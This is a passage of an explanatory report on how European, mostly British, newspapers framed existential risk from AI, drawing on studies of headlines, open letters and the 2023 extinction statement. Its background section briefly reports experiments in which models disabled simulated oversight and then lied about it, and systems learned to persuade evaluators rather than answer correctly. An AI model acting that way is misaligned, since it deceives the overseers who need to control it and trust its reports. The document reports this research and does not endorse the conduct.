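# How European newspapers present existential risk from AI, and what explainers and glossaries do for readers

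## Background: existential risk from AI, news frames and explanatory formats

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity's prospects never recover. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this worry in the early days of computing, but it reached general newspaper readers in Europe mainly through two waves of coverage, in 2023 and 2026. Few of those readers have any training in the field, so editors have supplemented news reports with explainers, which give the background of an issue, and glossaries, which list terms with short definitions. It is much harder to establish what readers took from this coverage than what the papers printed, and much of what commentators believe about its effects is assumption.

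### Four terms

AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, but writers differ on which harms it includes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, counts a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. That would cover harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), a paper by philosophers based mostly in Belgium, uses "AI safety" to mean research on catastrophic and existential outcomes.

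Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A misaligned system tends to act against those intentions. Whose intentions count is unsettled, since developers, users and society can want different things.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires this level of ability at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

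### The argument for existential risk

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument from Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. In plain steps it runs like this:

1. Developers build ever more capable systems, perhaps up to AGI and beyond.
2. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want, so a system may end up with goals that differ from ours.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction.
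4. If the system is far more capable than people, the resistance succeeds and people lose control for good.

Russell illustrates the difficulty of specifying goals with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. AI systems can show similar problems without being malicious or conscious. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at getting answers right.

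Many versions of the argument include an "intelligence explosion", an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A system that can improve its own intelligence would become better at improving it, and so would quickly pull far ahead of human ability. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that developers reportedly generate 75% of their new code with AI, and that some forecasters expect this feedback loop to speed up progress. This makes Good's premise look much less fanciful than it did, though it does not prove that a runaway process is under way. The argument does not depend on an explosion, since abilities that rose slowly past the human level would lead to the same outcome with more warning.

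According to Bengio and colleagues, a capable AI system with a bad goal could do damage only if people deployed it somewhere it had, or could get, the means to do so. A customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities than a system with access to cloud computing and permission to run code. Researchers have told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and watched them disable simulated oversight, then make false statements about having done so. Because the instruction strongly encourages this behaviour, the experiment is evidence that models can act this way, but only weak evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

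Misuse is a separate route to disaster that requires neither AGI nor a misaligned machine. A small group might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon that it could not have made otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies were releasing models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. News reports often mention both routes in the same sentence. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, warned in a United Nations release (2026) of catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users".

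### Grounds for doubt

Some experts hold that AI systems will never acquire the abilities a loss of control requires. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues themselves judged that systems could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a loss of control, since agents lost track of their progress and failed on longer tasks. That limitation is shrinking. In July 2026 the United Nations panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. If that pace holds, the panel expects agents soon to manage work that takes human programmers days or weeks. Nobody has the evidence to settle whether the odd behaviour seen in laboratories would grow into something uncontrollable in more capable systems.

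The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a different doubt, about goals, when she told the Spanish newspaper *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Defenders of the argument reply that understanding a value is different from being guided by it. Much of the philosophical disagreement is about whether a very capable mind could understand a value without being guided by it.

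Another objection is that people would simply stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". The researcher Blake Richards and co-authors pointed out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice and turn the computers off, although he has since voiced fears of existential risk himself, chiefly from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would by definition outdo people at planning and persuasion, and so could obtain resources and get round attempts to stop it. That reply applies only to a system that is already superintelligent, not to the decision whether to build one. On that decision, sceptics and those who warn of the risk are closer than they sound, since the Future of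 Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, was trying to influence it when it called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

Some critics argue that the danger comes from careless designers, credulous users and weak regulators rather than from AI itself, and that fixing these human failings would leave little need to study machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues agree that the danger comes from human failings, but reply that working out which ones matter most may require studying takeover scenarios. Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This objection concerns the effects of the debate and leaves open whether the risk is real.

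### Agenda setting and framing

Media researchers distinguish two ways news might influence its audience. In agenda setting, the more prominently the media cover an issue, the more important people think it is. Framing concerns how people interpret the issue. A frame is the selection and emphasis by which a news story suggests what a problem is, who caused it and what should be done.

Suppose a company publishes a safety test in which an AI model, while doing an office task, switched off a monitoring program. Two invented headlines for that event:

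- "AI model shuts down its own watchdog"
- "Pre-release test exposes gap in company's AI monitoring"

Both headlines are accurate. The watchdog headline presents a machine that acts on its own, and readers may wonder whether anyone can contain it. The other presents a company with a defect to repair, found by a procedure that worked. The implied remedy also changes, from stopping the machine to improving the tests.

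Real headlines differ in the same way. When the UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026), on the American technology site eWeek, led with the absence of any guarantee of safety. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, from the Nigerian press freedom organisation Media Rights Agenda, led with benefits that might not reach everyone. *‘The science is here’* (UN News, 2026), from the UN's own news service, led with a welcome for the report. None of these articles comes from a European newspaper. They don't misstate the report, whose summary covers protein research and breast cancer screening as well as loss of control.

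Showing that a news frame influenced readers requires evidence from readers, preferably from experiments in which different people read different versions of a text. Finding the frame in an article is not enough, because a reader may skip the article, distrust the outlet or have made up their mind long ago.

### News report, explainer, glossary

A news reporter sets out to tell readers what happened, when, and according to whom. GDN Online, the site of a Bahraini daily, covered the UN report this way, writing that a panel "warned yesterday" that there are no guarantees against catastrophic harm and then quoting Bengio. A reader can understand the warning accurately without learning how the harm would come about.

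Explainers are meant to give newcomers that background, often as questions and answers or as scenarios. *AI explained*, subtitled "Why the world needs to act now", is an explainer on the same report from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). Its headings include "What is the United Nations doing?", and it closes with a "bottom line" that AI is neither good nor bad in itself. UNRIC is explaining the UN's own work, but newspaper journalists also have to choose which questions to answer, and that choice does much to frame the issue. Asking "why act now?" instead of "should anyone act?" assumes that action is needed.

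Of the explanatory formats, the glossary has the most modest aim, which is to define a word in a sentence or two without making an argument. Readers therefore have little reason to be on guard. Yet an editor can settle a dispute through a definition without mentioning the dispute. If AI safety is defined as the prevention of catastrophe, for example, bias and privacy are excluded from the field. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues calls AGI "hypothetical", which describes the state of the technology as well as the meaning of the word. It has no entry for superintelligence. Glossaries also don't explain the steps that connect their terms, so someone who looks up alignment, AGI and superintelligence will find three definitions but not the argument that links them.

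### Why the subject is hard to report

Reporters work from events, and human extinction has never happened, so they can only cover warnings, open letters, resignations and official documents. Some experts give a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe, known as p(doom), which can look like a fact because it is a number. The United Nations panel describes a similar problem for policymakers, who need evidence to make decisions but may not get it until it is too late.

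Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides of the debate, including Bengio, use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms. They also note that philosophers count permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as existential, while people in the AI debate mostly mean extinction. So a reporter who repeats "catastrophic harm" from a press release may be passing on a claim about human extinction or about something much smaller, and readers cannot tell which from the phrase alone. The United Nations panel calls even "artificial intelligence" a "moving target".

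The people who know most about AI tend to have a stake in the debate, and this is true on both sides. AI companies largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he dismissed much of the talk of existential risk as speculative. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper that finds the popular objections inadequate, works for the Future of Life Institute.

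Sources that look independent can also overlap. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so a journalist who cites both documents as separate confirmation is partly citing the same person twice. This doesn't make the experts wrong, but readers need to know their affiliations. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference that comes from a for-profit AI company or mostly from its staff. A newspaper reporter has to explain such ties in the text, where space is limited.

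### What researchers have studied so far

Research on AI in the news has grown quickly. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) gives the best overview of it. The paper is a scoping review (a systematic search to establish what a field has and has not examined). In March 2025, Sanguinetti searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for peer-reviewed articles published since 2020 with AI or ChatGPT in the title and terms for news media and representation in the title or abstract. The search returned 385 results, and Sanguinetti added ten articles found earlier. After removing duplicates, Sanguinetti screened 305 articles and kept 55.

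Of those 55 studies, 23 cover only English-language media, typically large titles such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Another 14 cover only other countries, most of them European, and ten compare countries or regions. The imbalance is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it, since Sanguinetti searched in English and left out books and conference papers. For research on Europe, this means that findings about "the media" are often based on large British and American newspapers.

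News coverage of AI is mostly positive and sometimes promotional. Journalists rely on industry sources and treat AI largely as business news. Criticism increased as the technology spread, first from about 2015 and again after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Two studies found roughly six times as many AI articles in the six months after the launch as in the six months before. Early British coverage of ChatGPT tended to be sensational, while Spanish coverage tended to be distrustful. Explanatory journalism also increased. Sanguinetti finds that journalists consistently speculate about the future, in both hopeful and fearful articles, at the expense of close attention to what existing systems do. The risks named in the review are mostly immediate, such as those to privacy and jobs or from bias and surveillance, so its findings on tone cannot be assumed to apply to stories about extinction.

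Scholars who work on AI had made a similar complaint before ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 of them in the summer of 2020. The interviewees said that the familiar stories about AI swing between threat and easy solution, and that this misleads the public. The study reports expert opinion and did not measure news coverage or its readers.

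Claims about media influence depend most on evidence connecting how media represent AI with how the public sees it. Many of the studies in Sanguinetti's review call for such research, and the review lists the lack of it among the main gaps in the field.

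## The extinction warnings of 2023 in the British press

Four events between March and November 2023 brought the possibility of human extinction from AI to the attention of British newspaper readers: an open letter, a one-sentence statement, a remark by a government adviser and an international summit. Similar warnings continued after 2023. In September 2026, a resignation at the AI company Anthropic set off the second wave of coverage. Fortune (2026) counted the resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at leading AI companies since 2023.

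### British coverage before ChatGPT

Newspapers had been writing about existential risk from AI for years before the 2023 warnings. Nerlich (2023) traced the subject's history in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog. On 8 June 2023 she searched the Nexis news database for "existential risk" together with terms for AI and found more than 2,000 English-language articles going back to 2005. That was too many to read for a blog post, so she narrowed the search to British newspapers, which left about 200. Her account of speakers and metaphors comes from this smaller set.

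The earliest British article, from 2007, previewed a television series whose guests included the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, was the most prominent voice from 2012. He had co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. Stephen Hawking joined the coverage in 2014, and Elon Musk's name appeared more often from 2015. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, followed in 2023.

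The metaphors were mostly weapons and the supernatural. Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and spoke of "summoning the demon". Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. In April 2023 the *Financial Times* wrote of a race to "God-like AI". Nerlich wonders, with some reason, whether a bomb is the right comparison, since a bomb goes off all at once, whereas several versions of the argument for existential risk involve a gradual loss of control. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, whom Nerlich describes as a lone voice, offered an alternative in 2015. He pointed out that Ebola and HIV do enormous damage without any intelligence, and that simple programs running at scale might too.

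Nerlich's survey is informal. She did not code the articles, and a search for "existential risk" will miss a story that only describes AI "wiping out humanity". The survey still helps show how new some of the vocabulary was, since Nerlich had come across "alignment" only in connection with car tyres when she began drafting the post.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter described a race to build digital minds that no one, not even their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The institute was not asking for a halt to AI research in general, and the pause would not have affected most companies that use or build AI. More than 50,000 people signed within two months.

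The *Financial Times* described the letter's request plainly, as a six-month moratorium on training certain systems. On 29 March, the *Daily Mail* ran a feature of some 2,000 words headlined "Could AI destroy humanity?" Its writer asked whether we were creating "a monster that will enslave rather than serve us", and ended by suggesting that developers give up on AI altogether. Hardly anything in the letter supports that suggestion. The headline is more accurate, since parts of the letter do concern existential risk.

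*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, analyses the *Mail* feature and four other articles. Horváthová searched a newspaper database for British articles on AI as an existential threat in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. She judged 196 of the 423 results relevant, from 33 newspapers. Most of these mentioned the risk only in passing. In the five she read closely, the writers tended to quote an influential person on the danger and then change the subject, and they said little about how a catastrophe would happen. One of the five, an opinion piece in *The Guardian* headed "The apocalypse isn't coming", dismissed the idea as a distraction.

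Five articles are too few to represent all 196, and Horváthová chose them for variety. She also says that she is on the political left and that she came to the topic because the media's interest in "distant apocalyptic futures" irritated her. But her observation that explanations are missing is easy to check against the articles, and it matters more for readers than her broader argument that the coverage amounts to myth-making.

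There is some direct evidence of what the letter's signatories believed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the contributors. Almost none had signed with much hope that the pause would happen. A large majority did not, in one respondent's words, "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter warn about.

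Some people signed the letter despite disagreeing with much of it. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. These signatories wanted AI companies to slow down, regulators to act or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. When Struckman and Kupiec asked signatories what worried them, many talked about misinformation, fraud, job losses and the concentration of power. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi told them. A few, including the programming researcher James Koppel, shared the letter's existential focus.

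The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed, and about three quarters of the people contacted did not reply. Signatories with doubts may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who fully agreed with the letter. The paper therefore cannot establish what share of the 50,000 signatories expected a catastrophe. It does show that a signature was poor evidence of that belief, even among the experts whose names gave the letter its authority.

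### Counting headlines, January to May

Individual headlines can be unrepresentative, and the most alarming ones are the easiest to remember. For *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) searched a news database for British articles published between 1 January and 30 May 2023 with a term such as "AI", "ChatGPT" or "Bard" in the headline, and kept 671. They sorted the headlines by inductive thematic analysis, developing the categories from the headlines themselves instead of starting with a fixed list.

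| Theme | Headlines | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% | "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" |
| Explanation or information | 173 | 26% | "ChatGPT set for upgrade to turn words into video" |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% | "Artificial intelligence ‘will let us work four-day week’, claims job expert" |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% | "Mayor threatens to sue after ChatGPT claims he was jailed for bribery" |
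| Experiments by journalists | 28 | 4% | "I made ChatGPT my secretary for a week" |
| Humour | 24 | 4% | "ChatGPT wrote the ‘UK’s next Eurovision song’" |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% | "Me, myself and AI" |

The "impending danger" theme in the top row, which accounts for over a third of British AI headlines, covers any headline that used strong language about coming harm, not only those about extinction. The example in the table concerns jobs. Another headline in the group mentioned "annihilation", but the story was about Musk launching a rival chatbot. Roe and Perkins do not report how many of the 248 headlines were about human extinction. The quarter of headlines in the second row were not all for explainers, since many announced new features in products such as Bing or Snapchat.

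The monthly total rose from 38 headlines in January to 195 in May. Danger headlines were common across the political range, making up 47% of the headlines in *The Times* and 32% in *The Guardian*. The *Daily Mail* had the lowest share, 29%, despite its feature on the destruction of humanity, but the sample includes only about thirty of its headlines. The count gives a front-page splash the same weight as a short item inside the paper.

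Data collection stopped on the day the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement, so the study also omits the next morning's front pages. Roe and Perkins suggest that sensational headlines may foster "unnecessary anxiety and fear", but they had no data from readers. They name a comparison with opinion polls as the logical next step.

### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Meyer (2023) noted in the American magazine *Fortune* that many leading figures who had not signed the March letter did sign this statement. Its brevity probably helped, because it left signatories with no policy to disagree about.

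The sentence is a recommendation about priorities. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, though it assumes there is some risk of it. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly sign it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

*What the papers say* (2023), a round-up by the Press Association news agency published in The Independent, describes twelve front pages from the morning after the statement. Three led with AI. *The Times* reported experts' fears that AI posed "as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war or pandemic" unless governments regulated it, and the *Daily Mail* and the *i* both said AI could wipe out humanity. Four papers led with a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages, and the *Daily Star* led with a story about a Russian "espionage whale".

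"Could wipe out humanity" is blunt but defensible, since a risk of extinction means that extinction is possible. The wording in *The Times* departs further from the statement. The signatories had asked for AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, which does not mean that the two dangers are equally large. *The Independent* also equated the two in its headline "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn".

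Some coverage was more varied than the front pages suggest. According to the BBC's *Newspaper headlines* review for 31 May, *The Times* also reported that some experts thought existential threats were distracting people from more immediate dangers, such as damage to democracy. That same week, the weekly *New European* put an optimistic question on its cover, *What if Artificial Intelligence saves the planet?* (2023).

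### Signing and forecasting

Many headlines used the phrase "experts warn", which made several hundred signatories seem to share a single opinion. A reader could reasonably conclude that each of them expected, or at least seriously feared, the end of humanity. At least one signatory of the May statement, the American security expert Bruce Schneier, did not, and he was surprised to find the BBC reporting that AI "could lead to extinction". He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously without panic, and he had understood the statement to mean the same.

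It is hard to blame the BBC for this, because "extinction" is the fifth word of the statement and the headline appropriately qualified it with "could". Schneier's reading did not match the text he had signed. It was close to the *Times* version, which treated the comparison with nuclear war as the main point.

The organisers also encouraged people to treat signatures as declarations of belief. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He said it was a misconception that there were only a handful of "doomers". Journalists who assumed that the signatories were worried were following the organiser's lead. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* went further than the statement, presenting extinction risk as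 one of the world's most important problems. It also mentioned harms that AI was already causing, a subject that *The Times* attributed to critics of the existential focus.

The alarming reading was fair for some signatories. Altman had said earlier that year that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us" (Fortune, 2023), though he was describing the worst case, not predicting it. Struckman and Kupiec surveyed people who signed in March, but nobody seems to have done the same for those who signed in May, so the proportion who shared Schneier's view is unknown.

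In July, BCS, Britain's chartered institute for information technology, organised its own letter against what it called the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". BCS had already called the proposed pause unrealistic and argued it would help bad actors. That summer the journal *Nature* also published an editorial against "doomsday" talk.

### "Two years"

In early June 2023, Matt Clifford, who was advising Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on a new government AI taskforce, gave an interview to the British channel TalkTV. The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* quotes him at length, so readers can separate three claims.

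Clifford said that AI could already help people create recipes for bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks. Given where he expected the models to be in two years, he said, such threats "could kill many humans – not all humans". He separately placed a two-year timescale for computers to surpass human intelligence at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning that only optimists about the speed of progress would accept it. When the interviewer asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered, "I think it is not zero," and gave no date.

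So the two-year timeframe applied mainly to a warning about misuse, in which people use AI to kill other people. *The Independent*'s headline kept the two years and the words "kill many humans" but left out the human attackers. "AI could kill" presents the machine as the killer, and a reader who had seen extinction on the front pages all the previous week would naturally think of an AI takeover. The words "not all humans" appear only well down the article.

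The radio station LBC published nearly the same report twice. The first version, LBC's *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two years* (2023), appeared late on 5 June, and its headline gets the claim about right. By the next morning, LBC had published a version credited to McShane (2023) with a sharper headline, *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’*. That headline still mentions weapons, but the picture caption omits them and describes AI systems killing many humans "within just two years' time". The opening sentences of the two reports are almost identical, so the change in emphasis came from whoever wrote the headline and caption.

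Other outlets compressed the remark further:

- *The Times* warned that AI could be powerful enough to "kill many humans" within two years, but according to the BBC's *Newspaper headlines* review for 6 June it also quoted Clifford on bioweapons and cyberattacks.
- The Week's *Ten Things You Need to Know Today* (2023) shortened the story to "AI human threat by 2025".
- Global Player's *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans' within 2 years*, a blurb for a radio programme, ran two claims together. In this version AI could both overtake human intelligence and kill many people within two years, although Clifford had called the first of these timescales bullish.

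The business technology site Verdict instead understated Clifford's view of the risk. It wrote that he believed there was a "zero" percentage chance of AI wiping out humanity, the opposite of what he had said. The same article opened with the claim that society might have just two years to save the world.

Clifford publicly objected to the headlines, which the Institution of Engineering and Technology's website reported he felt did not reflect his views. On Twitter he wrote that the short-term and long-term risks were real, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". Nobody seems to have complained to a press regulator. A complaint about accuracy would have been awkward to argue, because he had said the quoted words and the problem was which ones the editors chose.

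By mid-June the remark had become a joke. Nerlich describes a cartoon of two men in a pub, one of whom says, "They say AI could kill humans within two years." On the plus side, he adds, they can stop worrying about climate change. The cartoon leaves out the original remark's reference to bioweapons and the word "many" before "humans".

### From the statement to Brussels and Bletchley

The 22-word statement of May spread further than anything Clifford said. On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read all of it to the European Parliament in her annual speech. According to the official text, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), she first said that AI would improve healthcare, raise productivity and help with climate change. She then turned to "the very real threats" and introduced the statement as a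 warning from hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts.

Her quotation was exact, unlike most of the headlines. In May the sentence had been a plea to governments from its signatories, some of whom ran the companies building the technology. It gained new authority four months later, when the president of the European Commission used it as a reason for action. She then proposed a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported the proposal and said the experts had warned of an "urgent need" to mitigate the risk of extinction, although the word "urgent" is not in the statement.

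Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November. In June, *The Times* had run the headline "US will join Sunak summit to rein in ‘existential’ AI risk", the last in Nerlich's collection. The government's title for the event used the vaguer word "safety". Shortly after the summit, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked Clifford, who had been the prime minister's representative for it, whether he had a definition of safety behind it. According to the UK Parliament's transcript, he began by proposing to "zoom out" and consider the state of the technology. If an MP who followed the subject professionally had to ask, newspaper readers can hardly have known whether a "safety" summit was about extinction, biased algorithms or both.

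Trade unions and civil society groups used the summit to draw attention to immediate harms. In an open letter to Sunak, they called it a missed opportunity, dominated by big technology companies, that left out the workers AI would affect most. *The Guardian* ran an article on how the emphasis on apocalyptic risk helped business. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), the campaigners' record of their own press coverage, has 49 entries for the week from 30 October, including the *Financial Times* and the BBC's evening television news. Because it lists only coverage that mentioned or featured them, it doesn't show how many other reports dwelt on catastrophe. It does show that their objection reached a large audience, partly through papers that had also covered the extinction warnings. The *Daily Mail*, which in March had asked whether AI could destroy humanity, now carried the critics'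 complaint that Big Tech was grading its own homework.

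## Measuring risk and anxiety in European AI news

More than a third of the British headlines that Roe and Perkins collected in early 2023 warned of some danger, but their count combined warnings about job losses and the end of humanity. Four larger research projects help to separate the two and show how alarming the rest of the news is. All four rely heavily on software to sort the texts. The most recent articles in their samples date from July 2025, before the second wave of coverage.

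### How often articles mention extinction

For a direct count of extinction in the news, the best source is Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They began with GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world, and searched it for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms. The terms range from "ChatGPT" to "driverless car", "weapons system" and "virtual reality". The search returned 1,218,058 links, and the sample then shrank in five steps:

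1. The researchers kept only national news outlets, which removed company and technical blogs and left 235,636 links.
2. They kept only outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had placed on a left-to-right political scale, which left 163,314.
3. Their software managed to download 42,853 articles. Most of the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared.
4. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged that 32,439 of the articles described some effect of AI on people or society.
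5. GPT-4o then summarised every harmful effect in a sentence. It listed 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles.

Two authors sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the whole collection. An article counts towards a category if at least one of the harms it mentions belongs there. A long feature on the end of humanity therefore counts the same as a business story that quotes one worried executive in its last paragraph.

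The existential category covers human extinction and the collapse of civilisation caused by AI. The table gives the percentage of articles in each category, out of all articles that described a harm.

| Type of risk | All regions | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6 | 52.2 | 50.9 |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias) | 32.9 | 34.3 | 32.9 |
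| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Content safety (hate speech, sexual deepfakes) | 8.3 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| Existential | 7.2 | 9.0 | 6.7 |

These percentages cover only the articles in which GPT-4o found a harm. The 7.2% that mentioned existential risk amounts to about 1,180 articles, which is under 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers downloaded.

Europe and the Middle East share the highest figure for existential risk. European articles also have higher figures than North American ones in every other row of the table, and the difference is proportionally larger for content safety. They seem to mention more kinds of harm in general, including extinction.

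This part of the sample is also unrepresentative of Europe, because Britain and Ireland supplied 87% of the 7,081 European articles that the researchers downloaded. Malta supplied 359, more than Germany (253) or France (217), because the search was restricted to English. Italy supplied 26, and Spain, Poland and the Netherlands supplied none. The 9.0% is a reasonable estimate for free English-language news sites, most of them British or Irish, but it provides almost no information about what people read in German, French or Italian.

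GPT-4o's sorting adds some error. In the hand-sorted sample, the authors put 38 harms in the existential category. GPT-4o found 36 of them but added about 12 that did not belong, so its total was roughly a quarter too high. If it made the same mistakes throughout, the true figures would be closer to 6% worldwide and 7% in Europe. In the instructions printed in the paper's appendix, the definition beside "existential threats" is mistakenly about unequal access to AI and fairness. GPT-4o presumably relied on the label, since it found most of the right cases.

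The choice of categories can matter more than errors in sorting articles into them. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted articles from six countries using a scheme that has no separate category for extinction. An AI system that pursues its own goals against human wishes falls under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", along with a system that works badly. Someone who uses AI to build a biological weapon falls under malicious use. Britain came slightly below the United States on system safety (18.9% against 20.1%) but well above it on malicious use (38.0% against 31.1%). This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the system safety category is much broader. But the six-country figures alone give no reason to think that British outlets paid special attention to runaway AI.

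### The tone of headlines

Newspapers could rarely mention extinction and still be fearful about AI in other ways, so tone has to be measured separately. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament's European Science-Media Hub, contains the largest such measurement. It analyses 293,729 articles that mainstream outlets published between January 2022 and July 2025. The abstract describes the outlets as European, but they are from around the world, and the report gives no separate figures for the tone of European news.

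The collection included only articles with a term such as "generative AI" or "large language model" in the title or roughly the first 300 characters. The researchers translated the terms into all the official EU languages and several others. The list left out "ChatGPT" and, in most languages, plain "AI". An article that opened with "AI could wipe out humanity" would not have qualified unless it also mentioned generative AI within a few lines. The main topics that the report lists for May and June 2023 include Nvidia's share price and Google's search engine, but not the extinction statement of 30 May. The Greek search terms included the ordinary phrase for artificial intelligence, which probably explains why another main topic for May was the Greek state's use of AI to find undeclared swimming pools.

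A language model classified each headline, in English translation, as positive, neutral or negative. Positive headlines were the largest group throughout the period, and fewer than 30% of articles were negative. The review of 55 studies also found coverage mostly positive.

The classifier makes errors, but they are too small to overturn the result. When the researchers tested it on translated news headlines, it identified 77% of the negative ones, and 86% of the headlines it labelled negative were in fact negative. At those rates, if it labelled 30% of headlines negative, the true share would be about 34%.

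A more serious problem is that a headline's sentiment does not show whether it presents AI as frightening. Many of the positive headlines were about investment or start-ups winning awards, and the negative ones included start-ups going bankrupt. A sentiment score treats a bankruptcy just like a warning about the end of the world. The researchers also used software to look for 14 news frames, of which the economic and policy frames were especially common. None of the 14 was existential risk, so a story about extinction would have been classified under something like security or health and safety.

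Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues separately analysed another 4,813 articles from sites that fact-checkers or the EU's diplomatic service had linked to false information. These sites ran some of the most lurid headlines, including one from the Spanish site Okdiario about an AI "Apocalypse" and panicking scientists. Leaving them out makes the mainstream look a little calmer, but they published less than 2% of all the articles.

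### Warnings and unnamed risks

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, examined the body of articles as well as the headlines. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites. Eight of the sites are American, five are Indian and five are British, including the BBC, *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mail*. The articles cover the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They extracted 49,120 sentences that mention AI from these articles.

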